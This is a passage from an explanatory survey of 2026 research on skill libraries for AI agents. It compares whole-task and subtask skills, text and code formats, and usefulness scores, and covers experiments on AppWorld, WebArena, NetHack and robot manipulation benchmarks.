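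The best model at a task wasn't necessarily the best at extracting skills for it. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 scored highest without skills, but the skills it extracted gave the smallest average gain, 1.7 points. Skills extracted by the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the largest, 5.9 points. Skills based only on failures were consistently the worst, but on ALFWorld the best mix of experience contained more failures than successes, probably because failed attempts reveal invalid actions and dead ends.

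Huang and colleagues then tested whether one can recognise a good skill by reading it. They gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skills for the same model and domain and asked which would work better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, slightly below chance. When the skills' effects differed by at least 5 points, it chose correctly only 15.8% of the time.

They next analysed pairs with large differences and found that the better skills explained how particular failures happen, gave specific actions instead of general advice, and listed risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 chose the better skill in 73.8% of the pairs, though that figure is probably too high because the criteria came from the same results. In a better test, using new skills, Huang and colleagues added the criteria to the extractors' instructions. The resulting skills did better in all nine combinations they tried, by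 1.6 points on average. Asking instead for general qualities such as clarity, completeness and good formatting made the skills worse in six of the nine.

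## How large and how abstract should a skill be, and should it be text or code?

An agent that has just bought a steel kettle on shop A can save the whole purchase as one skill, or save searching, filling the basket and paying as three. It can write each skill as a program or as notes. Earlier comparisons changed several things at once. For example, ASI's tested functions beat Agent Workflow Memory's untested notes on WebArena, but one note may also cover much more of a task than one function, so we can't tell from the scores which difference mattered. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) varied skill size and format separately and kept nearly everything else the same.

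### One skill per task or one per subtask

The study used two agents. The whole-task agent attempts a task in one continuous run and then writes one skill about it. The subtask agent cycles through three roles. A planner proposes the next subtask, an executor carries it out, and a summariser condenses the result for the next round. This agent writes one skill after each subtask. Both agents follow the same instructions for writing skills, and before each task or subtask they retrieve up to five stored skills by comparing descriptions.

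A text skill states the procedure in one line, then notes anything surprising, such as a login command that expects `username` rather than `email`. A code skill is a Python function. The agents save skills whether or not they solve the task, and 75% to 83% of the skills came from failed tasks.

One of the tasks was to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart. The whole-task agent turned its attempt into one function, `place_weightlifting_benches_order`, which empties the cart, puts the benches back, finds a valid payment card and places the order. The product is a parameter, but it defaults to "weightlifting bench". The subtask agent wrote one function that logs in and fetches the cart, another that removes items that don't match a keyword, and a third that pays with a valid card. Each could help with other orders. However, they don't fit together perfectly, because the login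 function returns the cart without the access token that the other two need.

Feng and colleagues ran eleven models, from small Qwen and Gemma models to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three benchmarks. AppWorld has 417 tasks in which the agent writes Python to operate simulated apps. OfficeBench has 300 tasks involving email, spreadsheets and documents. KramaBench has 92 questions that require analysing scientific data files. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, compared with the same agent without skills.

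| | Whole task, text | Whole task, code | Subtask, text | Subtask, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | −1.1 | −3.9 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| OfficeBench | −1.7 | −7.4 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| KramaBench | −0.9 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −4.1 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| Model–benchmark pairs that improved / got worse | 10 / 21 | 10 / 21 | 20 / 12 | 16 / 15 |

Measuring each agent against its own baseline matters because the subtask agent scored 2.7 points higher than the whole-task agent even without skills. It also used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens per task, depending on the model.

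The average changes are small, but results vary widely between models. Whole-task skills mainly helped agents that did very badly without them. Text skills raised Qwen3-235B from 7.4% to 18.0% on AppWorld, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 68.1% to 58.0% with text and 52.3% with code. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27.3% to 1.0% with code. It stopped within two steps in 69% of its tasks because it called a retrieved whole-task function once and then ended the task. GPT-OSS-120B's losses on the three benchmarks account for nearly half of the 4.1-point average drop for whole-task code.

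Subtask skills sometimes lowered scores too. Text skills reduced Gemma-3-27B's score on OfficeBench from 24.0% to 19.0%, and Gemini lost 1.5 points with text and 2.8 with code on KramaBench. On AppWorld, however, Gemini gained 4.1 points with text and 9.2 with code, the clearest case of code outperforming text. Stronger models did not generally benefit more from code than from text, so this result may be specific to Gemini.

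To test whether the subtask agent's gains came from its skills or from its way of working, Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the library that the subtask agent had built by the same point in the sequence of tasks. With Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, the whole-task agent scored 9.9 points higher on average with these skills than with its own. The smaller skills raised its success 12.4 points above the no-skill baseline on AppWorld, but only brought it back to about the baseline on the other two benchmarks. The 9.9 points probably overstate the typical difference, since GPT-OSS-120B had performed unusually badly with its own whole-task functions.

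The effect of skill size seems robust. When Feng and colleagues reran four models with the tasks in a different order, the average effects had the same signs and roughly the same sizes. With shorter instructions for writing skills, the subtask agent also beat the whole-task agent in every combination of benchmark, format and instructions.

### A score for usefulness

A skill can be too narrow, like a recipe for ordering weightlifting benches, or too vague, like "check your work". Feng and colleagues measure both problems using only the text of the skill and the tasks. Let c₁, …, c_N be the cosine similarities between a skill and each of N task instructions.

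Specificity measures how close the skill comes to at least one task:

specificity = Pr[ max cⱼ ≥ cos(tᵢ, tₖ) ]

Here tᵢ and tₖ are two randomly chosen tasks, so specificity is the share of task pairs that are no more similar to each other than the skill is to its nearest task.

Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's similarity spreads over the tasks:

pⱼ = exp(cⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(cᵢ/τ)

abstractness = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / N

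The first line turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ is 0.1, so a similarity that is 0.1 higher gives a share about 2.7 times as large. The exponential in the second line works as an effective number of tasks, which is 1 if one task has the entire share and N if all tasks have equal shares. Utility is the product of specificity and abstractness.

Suppose there are four tasks, whose six pairs have similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.6:

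| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a steel kettle on shop A | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Put a product in a shop's basket | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Check your work | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The kettle skill is more similar to its nearest task than any two tasks are to each other, so its specificity is 1. But that task has 99% of the share, so the effective number of tasks is 1.05 and the abstractness is 1.05/4 = 0.26. The basket skill's highest similarity to a task is 0.5, which is at least as high as the similarity of four of the six task pairs, so its specificity is 4/6 = 0.67. Its effective number of tasks is 3.58, so its abstractness is about 0.9. "Check your work" has the same similarity, 0.15, to every task, so its abstractness is 1. Only one pair of tasks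 is less similar than that, so its specificity is 1/6 = 0.17.

In the experiments, subtask skills were slightly less specific but much more abstract than whole-task skills, and text skills had higher utility than code skills on every benchmark. Feng and colleagues ranked tasks by the average utility of the skills the agent retrieved, then divided the ranking into ten equal groups. The rank correlation between utility and success, which is 1 when both put the groups in the same order, was 0.98 for the whole-task agent and 0.95 for the subtask agent. With an embedding model that played no part in retrieval, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.95.

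Averaging over large groups removes most of the variation between tasks, so these correlations are less impressive than they look. They may also partly reflect which benchmark a task came from. Retrieved skills had a utility of about 0.25 on AppWorld, 0.28 to 0.29 on OfficeBench and 0.32 to 0.36 on KramaBench, and average success rates rise in the same order. The ranking seems to have mixed the three benchmarks, in which case the high-utility groups would have contained more KramaBench tasks.

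A second test avoids this problem by keeping the tasks fixed. Feng and colleagues split each library at its median utility and had the whole-task agent repeat every task with only one half. The table gives success rates in %, averaged over the same two models and both formats. The last column gives the models' average score without skills in the main experiment.

| | Whole-task skills, high half | Whole-task skills, low half | Subtask skills, high half | Subtask skills, low half | No skills |
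|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15.4 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 29.6 | 17.4 |
| OfficeBench | 30.3 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 37.7 |
| KramaBench | 38.3 | 36.9 | 46.7 | 45.8 | 42.3 |

The high-utility half beat the low-utility half in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points, though the confidence intervals overlap in five of them. The utility score therefore gives some information about which skills help, but it captures only part of what makes subtask skills better. The low-utility half of the subtask library beat the high-utility half of the whole-task library on every benchmark, and whole-task skills stayed below the no-skill baseline even without their low-utility half.

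### Similar text, missing function

This is likely because the score depends only on text similarity. Two skills with the same description get the same utility even if one works and the other does nothing. A different embedding model doesn't help, because it still compares text with text.

In one published example from the weightlifting task, the subtask agent stored a text skill described as "Complete a task by placing an order for items in Amazon cart". Its procedure only calls `complete_task()`, the command that ends the task. The description would match any shopping task well, but an agent that retrieved the skill to place an order and followed it would finish without buying anything.

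Relevance to a task does not separate helpful skills from harmful ones. Feng and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether sampled skills were relevant to the tasks they came from. It judged 98% to 100% of them relevant under all four combinations of size and format, but two of those combinations lowered success on average.

A better score would compare what a skill lets the agent do with what the task requires. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, using 23 tasks and skills from public marketplaces. For each task, a language model read the full instructions of five candidate skills and ranked them by relevance. The researchers then tested all five with three setups, each a different combination of model and agent software. In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and setup, the top-ranked skill did worse than a lower-ranked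 one.

One task was to put laboratory measurements into common units, which meant working out which values were in the wrong unit. The top-ranked candidate, a medical unit converter, needed to be told which units to convert from and to. The second-ranked candidate included normal ranges, which help to spot values in the wrong unit.

Cheng and colleagues then had a model break each task into basic operations and judge how well each skill supported them. Full support counted 1, partial support 0.5, no support 0 and a conflict with the task −1, and the skill's score was the average. Choosing the skill with the highest score raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4.35, 4.35 and 5.80 percentage points in the three settings. Each setting had 69 runs, so these gains amount to only three or four more successful runs, which is weak evidence. The model judges a skill by reading it, not running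 it, so it can accept a procedure that looks complete but fails when run.

### What a skill should leave out

The utility score describes how abstract a finished skill is, but an agent also needs guidance on what to write down. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MIND-Skill*, sort what an agent might take from a successful trajectory into three kinds of content. For the kettle they might be:

| Kind of content | Example | What to do |
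|---|---|---|
| Procedure that is useful elsewhere and hard to guess without experience | Close any pop-up, then check that the basket has gained an item | Keep |
| What the instruction already implies | Find the kettle and add it to the basket | Leave out |
| Details that only the source trajectory could supply | Click `search-box` and choose "Silver" | Leave out |

A skill that only restates the user's request adds nothing, and one full of details from its source task may fail on the next task.

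In *MIND-Skill*, one agent writes a skill from a successful trajectory, and a second agent attempts the same task with only the skill and the task instruction. The second agent's instructions never change, so any improvement should come from the skill. The system tests whether the attempt succeeded, and a language model judges whether it followed the same strategy as the original. A third check covers how the skill is written, including whether details from the original trajectory leaked in. A model then uses the criticism to revise the first agent's instructions, for up to eight rounds.

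The check on leaked details is necessary because the other two checks would reward copying those details into the skill. If the second agent fails because it guesses the wrong name for a data field, the easiest repair is to put the right name in the skill. Li and colleagues tell the revising model not to do this and to have the skill direct the agent to the documentation instead. One set of revised instructions gives "Call show_song_privates to check if liked is true" as a bad example and "Call the endpoint that exposes user-specific state flags" as a good one.

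They tested the skills with Qwen3.5-122B on AppWorld's two test sets and on BFCL-v3, a benchmark for calling software functions over several turns. Success rates in % were:

| | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | BFCL-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 55.4 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Skills written once, no revision | 63.7 | 45.1 | 68.7 |
| Trace2Skill | 67.3 | 46.8 | 72.7 |
| MIND-Skill | 71.4 | 51.8 | 77.3 |
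| – without the check on writing and leaks | 64.3 | 46.5 | – |
| – without the comparison of strategies | 66.1 | 45.8 | – |
| – without the test of success | 68.5 | 48.0 | – |

Without the check on writing and leaks, the system loses most of its gain from revision on the normal set. That check also covers completeness and conciseness, so the drop isn't due to leaks alone.

Whole-task skills do not always lower scores, although they may be more sensitive to bad source material. Each *MIND-Skill* skill covers a whole training task, and even the unrevised skills added 8.4 points on the AppWorld challenge set. In Feng and colleagues' study, whole-task skills lowered the average score on the same 417 tasks. The sources may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues used successful attempts by a strong model, or the official solution when that model failed, whereas most of Feng and colleagues'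 skills came from failures. The two studies also used different models and chose skills differently.

The studies also disagree about whether skills should include specific names. Feng and colleagues required their text skills to give the full name of every command, which Li and colleagues would count as leakage. AppWorld's test tasks use the same apps as its training tasks, so the names remain valid, but omitting them does little harm because agents can look them up in the documentation. A shop has no documentation explaining that its search box is behind a magnifying-glass icon. It makes more sense to move `search-box` into shop A's implementation than to delete it, because the agent will need it on every later visit.

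Abstract wording also has to suit the model that reads it. Qwen3.5-122B scored an average of 58.9% with skills written by GPT-5.4 and 59.1% with skills it had written itself. In one pair of skills from the same trajectory, GPT-5.4 used labels such as "Credential bootstrap" and added several careful checks, while Qwen used plainer terms. Among the test tasks that retrieved each skill, Qwen's version turned 12 more failures into successes than successes into failures, while GPT-5.4's turned only one more. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference in style, which is plausible but rests on a single pair.

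### Text against code

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, text beat code by 2.9 points for whole-task skills and by 1.4 points for subtask skills. Leaving out GPT-OSS-120B, which kept calling whole-task functions and stopping, would cut the whole-task gap to about 1.7 points. In ASI's WebArena tests, however, code beat text by 4.1 points.

Testing accounts for much of that difference. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* compared four arrangements on the WebArena shop:

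| Skill | Where the agent finds it | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | In its notes | 32.6 |
| Tested code | In its notes | 36.4 |
| Tested code rewritten as text | In its notes | 39.0 |
| Tested code | As an action it can call | 40.1 |

Tested text scored 6.4 points higher than untested text, or 4.2 points higher using the 34.8% that the main results give for untested text on this shop. Callable code beat tested text by only 1.1 points, about two tasks. Making the same code callable instead of only readable added 3.7 points, apparently because agents that could only read it often tried to call it anyway. An agent can test code by running it, and the resulting text keeps much of the benefit.

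Feng and colleagues' agents didn't use this advantage. The system deleted functions that failed to load but never checked that a function did its job. Feng and colleagues also told the agents to treat stored functions as reference material and write their own code. The handling of near-duplicates may have favoured text too. When a new text skill resembled one already in the library, the system added the new skill's lessons to the existing one, but it usually discarded a new function that resembled an old one.

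How much a code skill helps also depends on the environment. On AppWorld, the agent already works by writing Python, so a stored function saves it little effort, but on a website one call can replace a dozen clicks. When ASI's agents had to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, the agent with text skills took 27 steps and the agent with code skills took 4. In a set of long tasks on the WebArena shop, agents completed all the checkpoints with code skills and 68.3% with text skills.

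Text and code skills also carry risks that success rates don't capture. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 skills for research agents, points out that a skill without scripts leaves the agent to write the code, so the result is only as reliable as that code. Scripts bring security risks, and the project requires a test suite for every skill that includes them.

### Programs with instructions attached

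One compromise is to combine text and code in the same skill. *WebXSkill* represents a skill as a list of browser actions, each with a sentence explaining its purpose. In a shop's search skill, for example, one step clicks the element with the code `search` and has the explanation "Focus the main site search input". The system extracts these skills from practice attempts at invented tasks, replaces recorded values with parameters, and discards any skill whose actions fail in a test environment.

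The agent can use such a skill in two ways. In grounded mode it calls the skill and the program runs every action. In guided mode the program stays switched off, and the agent reads the steps and performs them itself. Success rates in % on 154 WebArena tasks and on WebVoyager, which uses live websites, were:

| Benchmark and model | No skills | Grounded | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
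| WebArena, Qwen3.5-122B | 45.5 | 48.7 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.5-9B | – | 44.2 | 49.4 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 71.9 | 86.1 | 82.7 |
| WebVoyager, Qwen3.5-9B | – | 71.9 | 84.9 |

GPT-5 did slightly better when the program ran, though the gap on WebArena is a single task. The two Qwen models did better when they followed the steps themselves, apparently because they recovered less well when a program went wrong. A third Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B, did better in grounded mode on both benchmarks despite being much smaller than the 122B model, so size alone doesn't determine which mode works better.

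Code skills work better with explanatory text attached, even when the program carries out every step. Without the explanations, GPT-5's grounded score on WebArena fell from 69.5% to 60.4%, one task more than it solved with no skills. Without the test run, the score fell to 55.2%, below the no-skill baseline. The drop without testing fits the results from AppWorld and OfficeBench, where untested whole-task functions did more harm than untested notes.

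Guided mode also lets the agent recover from a faulty skill. In one task, the agent had to change the shipping address on an order. The skill's five steps covered the street, city and postcode but not the state, which was in a drop-down menu. The agent noticed that the state was still wrong, reopened the form and corrected it. This flexibility takes more steps. On WebArena, guided mode averaged 10.5 steps per task, against 9.3 in grounded mode and 10.4 without skills.

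Letting the agent choose between running the program and following the steps didn't work. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-122B chose to run the program in at least 96% of cases. GPT-5 scored 66.2%, lower than with either mode alone, and Qwen scored 42.2%, lower than with no skills. Developers currently have to test each model to pick its mode.

The combination helps less on a new website, because the programs still refer to elements of the page where the agent learned them. *WebXSkill* itself describes such code as inherently difficult to transfer. The text does carry over. GPT-5 reached 85.1% on WebVoyager with guidance from WebArena alone, slightly more than the 82.7% it reached with guidance written for the WebVoyager sites. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing the site, and general advice about how shops and search pages work may be enough.

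The gain was less certain on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on more than 100 live sites. Three language models judged success. According to two of them, the WebArena skills beat MAP, the skill-free agent that predicts several actions at once, by 7.0 and 8.7 points. According to the third, they scored 0.7 points lower. The agent did not use the programs, so on an unfamiliar shop it has to click through every step until it has learned a program for that shop.

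## How do layered skills work in games and robotics, and when must an agent return to basic actions?

An agent that clicks through every step on an unfamiliar shopping site uses only primitive actions. In a layered agent, a language model picks a skill, and the skill's program issues primitive actions until it finishes or gives up. The program handles the small details, so the model makes fewer decisions, but the program can also run into a situation its author didn't plan for. The computer game NetHack is a good test of both effects because a successful game takes tens of thousands of turns or more, a single mistake can end it, and the game generates a new dungeon of more than 50 levels each time. The controls are also laborious. Throwing a javelin takes three actions: the throw command, the javelin's inventory letter, and a direction.

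### Keystrokes, skills or both

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeHack, a library of 78 NetHack skills written as Python programs, such as `explore`, `fight_melee` and `open_doors`. The researchers wrote the skills by hand from human knowledge of the game and fixed faults found in test games, some played by GPT-5. The agents didn't learn these skills and couldn't change them, so the experiment measures how much a good library helps, not whether an agent could build one.

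Some agents could choose only primitive actions, some only skills, and some both. All had the same map memory and the same text description of the game. Cupiał and colleagues ran 14 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, without any training on the game, for 64 games per setting (32 for GPT-5). The averages over the models were:

| | Primitives only | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
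| Progression (%) | 0.69 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| Game score | 83.9 | 318.3 | 291.0 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Cost per game ($) | 4.35 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| Tokens per game (millions) | 6.72 | 1.74 | 3.54 |

Progression is the estimated chance, based on records of human games, that a player who got as far as the agent would go on to win. Skills nearly tripled it to 1.98%, which is still close to the start of the game. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% with basic actions.

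Across 14 models, skills cut the average cost per game by 86%, mainly because the models made about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5 accounts for most of that average, at $50.41 per game with primitives and $6.44 with skills. The other 13 models averaged about $0.81 with primitives and $0.14 with skills, a similar percentage saving.

Giving models both skills and basic actions more than doubled the cost compared with skills alone and slightly lowered average progression. Six of the 14 models got further with both, but some weaker ones did much worse. Gemma3-12B's progression fell from 0.89% to 0.13%. With both, a model has to decide what to do and also whether to use a skill or a basic action.

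Skills help in MiniHack, a set of small custom levels built on the same game. Cupiał and colleagues gave GPT-5 seven tasks with 32 attempts each, and skills raised its success rate by 55 percentage points on average. Success rose from 28% to 97% in a task where the agent must find a wand and use it to kill a monster guarding the stairs. In the hardest task, which combines a maze, a lava river and a guarded staircase, GPT-5 succeeded in 25% of attempts with skills and in none with primitives.

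They also trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, on NetHack by reinforcement learning, with the change in game score as the reward. Averaged over the two models, the results were:

| | Dungeon level, before → after | Progression (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives only | 1.13 → 1.50 | 0.21 → 1.74 |
| Skills only | 2.47 → 5.18 | 1.54 → 3.91 |
| Both | 1.65 → 4.89 | 0.92 → 3.51 |

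The gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times as large with skills as with primitives, and 8.6 times as large with both. The gains in progression were only about 1.5 and 1.7 times as large. Progression also counts the character's experience level, so the agents with primitives probably got stronger on the upper floors without learning to go down. Each round of training also contained a fixed number of model decisions, and one skill call can cover many moves, so the agents with skills saw more of the game per round. The agents with skills were still ahead when Cupiał and colleagues plotted the results against training time.

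Building a library is a separate ability, and models differ greatly in it. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own skills, tools and notes for NetHack and revise them after every ten games, 40 times in all. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. Claude Opus 5 went from about 1,500 to 1,900, Opus 4.8 stayed near 700, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420. These scores aren't directly comparable with CodeHack's because the agents ran in a different set-up. Self-written tools can also fail suddenly. In the same study, Opus 5 was improving at the board game Go until an error in making a tool caused its performance to drop sharply at the last revision.

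### How control returns to the model

An option, as Sutton and colleagues define it, can start only in certain states. CodeHack doesn't restrict when skills can start, so the model can call any skill at any time, and a skill that doesn't fit the situation has to return control to the model.

The software that runs the skills updates its record of the game and checks for danger after every primitive action. If the character has lost health, or a hostile monster has just come within reach, the software interrupts the skill and the model chooses again. If a skill ends without taking any primitive action, the model can receive a short message reporting no progress. An agent that has both skills and primitive actions can also choose primitive actions directly, which the software treats as one-step skills.

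Each of these methods has a weakness. Interruption works only for the kinds of danger the programmers listed. The no-progress message appears only when a skill has done nothing, so a skill that takes the agent to the wrong room doesn't trigger it, and the model has to notice the mistake from the description of the game. Primitive fallback depends on the model choosing well, and Cupiał and colleagues observed that GPT-5 sometimes switched too late or used primitives aimlessly.

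In one of GPT-5's games, the agent solved a problem by falling back to primitive actions, but it was slow to do so. The agent was in a vault with 650 gold pieces, and a guard told it to drop them. The library has seven skills for dropping things, such as cursed items and unidentified potions, but none for dropping gold. The agent opened and cancelled unrelated menus, moved north and back south, and called `explore`, which took no steps. After the guard repeated the demand, the agent took four primitive actions to drop the gold with the `drop` command and walk east along the exit corridor. It then called `explore` again, and this time the skill worked.

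In another game, the library did contain the right skill, `fight_ranged`, but it failed to run. It returned a message that the character had no ranged weapon or ammunition, although the character was carrying a javelin. The agent threw the javelin using three primitive actions, killed the monster, walked over to the dropped weapons, and called `pickup_weapon`. An agent limited to skills would have had to rely on the mistaken message or find another way to fight. Cupiał and colleagues selected both games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often such recoveries succeed.

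Llama-3.1-8B still needed primitives after reinforcement learning. With both skills and primitives available, it used primitives for 32.0% of its calls, compared with 33.3% before training. In the median game, though, the share of primitives fell from 32.9% to 20.2% and the share of skills rose from 41.1% to 77.7%, largely because the model produced far fewer invalid commands.

### Removing part of the library

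To test how much primitives compensate for missing skills, Cupiał and colleagues deleted one family of skills at a time and had Gemma-4-31B play 64 games with each reduced library. With all 78 skills, the model's progression was 3.21% using only skills and 3.16% using both skills and primitives. That difference is well within the margin of error, so adding primitives to the complete library had no measurable benefit for this model. With only primitives, its progression was 1.45%.

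| Family removed | Number of skills | Examples | Damage with primitives available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and navigation | 16 | `explore`, `descend_stairs` | Largest |
| Doors and terrain | 11 | `open_doors`, `leave_shop` | Second largest |
| Combat | 9 | `fight_melee`, `zap_monster` | Third largest |
| Items and equipment | 23 | `pickup_armor`, `wear_boots` | Smaller |
| Food, recovery and clearing out | 19 | `pray`, `drop_cursed_items` | Smaller |

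The two biggest skill families mattered less than the nine combat skills, so the size of a library is a poor guide to what it covers. Without the exploration family, an agent limited to skills cannot deliberately take the stairs and makes little further progress. An agent with primitives can still walk to the stairs and press the key to go down, and it generally lost less when a family was removed. Removing the exploration family still hurt it most, because these models are bad at exploring a level one step at a time.

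### The same skill on a different robot

Every NetHack agent has the same controls, but robots differ in their arms, grippers and sensors, so one goal can need different commands on different robots. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, address this by separating a skill's goal from its implementation. A large model writes each skill in advance as a program, and the system tests it on a common robot arm. The system stores the program with the skill's preconditions, expected effects and required capabilities.

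When the skill moves to a new robot, the system compares those requirements with what the robot can do. A small model then edits only the parts that don't fit, such as a call to a command the robot lacks, and keeps the program's overall structure. Some facts, such as how an object responds to being gripped, only emerge while the robot is working, so the system inserts checks for them into the program. If a check predicts a problem, the small model patches lines that haven't run yet, which avoids restarting the skill or rewriting it from scratch.

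In simulated manipulation tasks with several kinds of robot, the system's success rate using a 7-billion-parameter model was 58.81 points higher than that of a model of the same size that wrote its programs from scratch. It came within 6.58 points of GPT-5.2-Codex, a much larger model that also wrote its programs from scratch. Part of the first gap must come from work the large model did in advance, since the system's small model started with tested programs.

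### Robot skills that agents build themselves

In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) present RoboSkill, a system in which general-purpose models control robots by writing programs that call the robot's movement and sensing commands. After a task, the model reviews its record of the task and writes a skill containing instructions, code and notes on what failed. For later tasks, it reads the skill descriptions in its library and selects up to three skills. The model doesn't have to run the stored code unchanged, so the basic commands are always available.

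Physical work makes basic actions necessary, because a command to grasp an object doesn't guarantee that the gripper holds it. In one task, moving cream cheese to a basket, a failed grasp led the agent to question its estimate of the table's height. The camera's depth reading was uncertain, so the agent lowered the arm until it touched the table, measured a height of about 0.446 metres, and used it for the next grasp. The procedure for finding the height can then go into the skill, but the number is specific to that table.

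Xie and colleagues tested four recent models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. Each model learned a skill for a task from one starting arrangement and then faced four others, which gives 40 trials per cell. The agent could reset the scene and try again for up to four hours. Each cell shows the success rate on the first attempt, in %, and then the average time in minutes:

| | No skills | One skill from the same task | Up to three skills |
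|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5 / 18.5 | 92.5 / 16.5 | 97.5 / 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5 / 94.5 | 67.5 / 39.9 | 52.5 / 35.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0 / 34.8 | 90.0 / 13.0 | 97.5 / 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0 / 80.9 | 67.5 / 30.4 | 80.0 / 22.3 |

All four models did better with skills, but most would have finished nearly every task without skills if allowed to retry. For those models, a skill mainly reduces time and failed attempts. Only GPT-5.6 Sol had much room to improve its eventual success rate, which rose from 82.5% to 97.5%.

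The last column doesn't establish reuse across tasks, because every model's choices always included the skill from the same task. Moving from one skill to three changes both the number of skills and their content, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the gain. The records list the skills available to the agent but not the ones it used. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success fell by 15 points with the extra skills.

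A separate test gave agents a skill from a paired task instead of one from the task itself. Some pairs were close, such as putting one coffee pot on a stove and putting two there, while others were loose, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and sliding a book into a desk organiser. Over 50 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rose from 30% to 44%, a gain of 14 points, compared with 40 points from a skill for the task itself. Claude Opus 5 went from 60% to 56%, a difference of two trials. Average time fell for both, from 86.0 to 66.3 minutes for Sol and from 77.0 to 43.5 for Opus. These averages include failed trials, so an agent that gives up early also lowers them.

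On real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 103 of 120 trials without skills and 113 with a skill for the same task. The gains varied by task, and when removing a string from a needle's eye, it succeeded in seven of ten trials without the skill and five with it.

### Passing skills from one model to another

Xie and colleagues also gave skills written by the four models to a fifth, Kimi K3, which did poorly by itself. Each skill was for the task being tested, and each row covers 50 trials.

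| Skills written by | Success on first attempt (%) | Eventual success (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 48 | 180.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 | 80 | 101.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 84 | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 92 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 94 | 52.4 |

Ten of the 50 trials in each row used the starting arrangement from which the skills came, which inflates the results. Even if Kimi K3 had succeeded at the first attempt in all ten, its success rate on the other 40 would be between 27.5% and 57.5%, depending on the source of the skills, compared with at most 15% without skills. The benefit is real, though smaller than in the table. Transfer also worked on real robots, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 30 trials on six easy tasks without skills and in 21 of 30 with skills written by GPT-6 Astra.

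Removing the code from the skills cut GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success on LIBERO-10 from 67.5% to 15.0%, below the 27.5% it achieved with no skill. The other three models' success rates changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. As with software tasks, whether text alone is enough depends on the model.

All these models controlled the robot through the same commands, so one model could run code written by another. Agents whose programs take different inputs can't share code this way.

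### Sharing the idea without the code

*RELIC* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of three agents whose programs can't be exchanged. In one problem, jobs pass through three processing stages, and each agent chooses the next job at its own stage. The first agent sees only its own queue. The second also sees how busy the stage before it is and how many jobs are waiting at the stage after it. The third sees the whole line, so a function written for it would need data that the first agent doesn't have.

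The agents therefore pass on principles in plain text and keep their code private. An example from another scheduling problem is to defer a task when a less busy teammate can process it much better. Learning works as follows:

1. A language model revises one agent's program. It works from a principle a teammate has revealed, from a principle in a shared public store, or from feedback on when that agent helps or harms the team.
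2. A trusted coordinator runs the team with the revised program, keeping the other two agents fixed, and measures the change in the team's score. It adopts the program if the score improves.
3. The language model turns the best new program into a short principle, leaving out code and variable names.
4. Other agents implement the principle using only the inputs they have. A public principle gains credit when a program based on it improves the team, and the system deletes principles with little credit.

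On six routing and scheduling problems, each at two sizes and with two sets of roles, RELIC had the best result in 16 of 24 comparisons. It was within 2% of the best in seven others and 16% behind in one. On four further problems, it was best in four of eight comparisons and within about 1% of the best in the rest. The rival methods improved each role separately, and Nguyen and colleagues switched off the part of one rival that would have let roles see each other's code. The results therefore support sharing principles over sharing nothing, but they don't show how sharing principles compares with sharing code where that is possible.

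How much the principles helped depended on the problem. On one scheduling problem, removing teammates' principles lowered the result by 13% to 14%, and removing feedback on the agent's own role lowered it by 6% to 11%. On two routing problems, removing the feedback had the larger effect, lowering the result by 6% to 10%, while removing teammates' principles lowered it by 3% to 4%.

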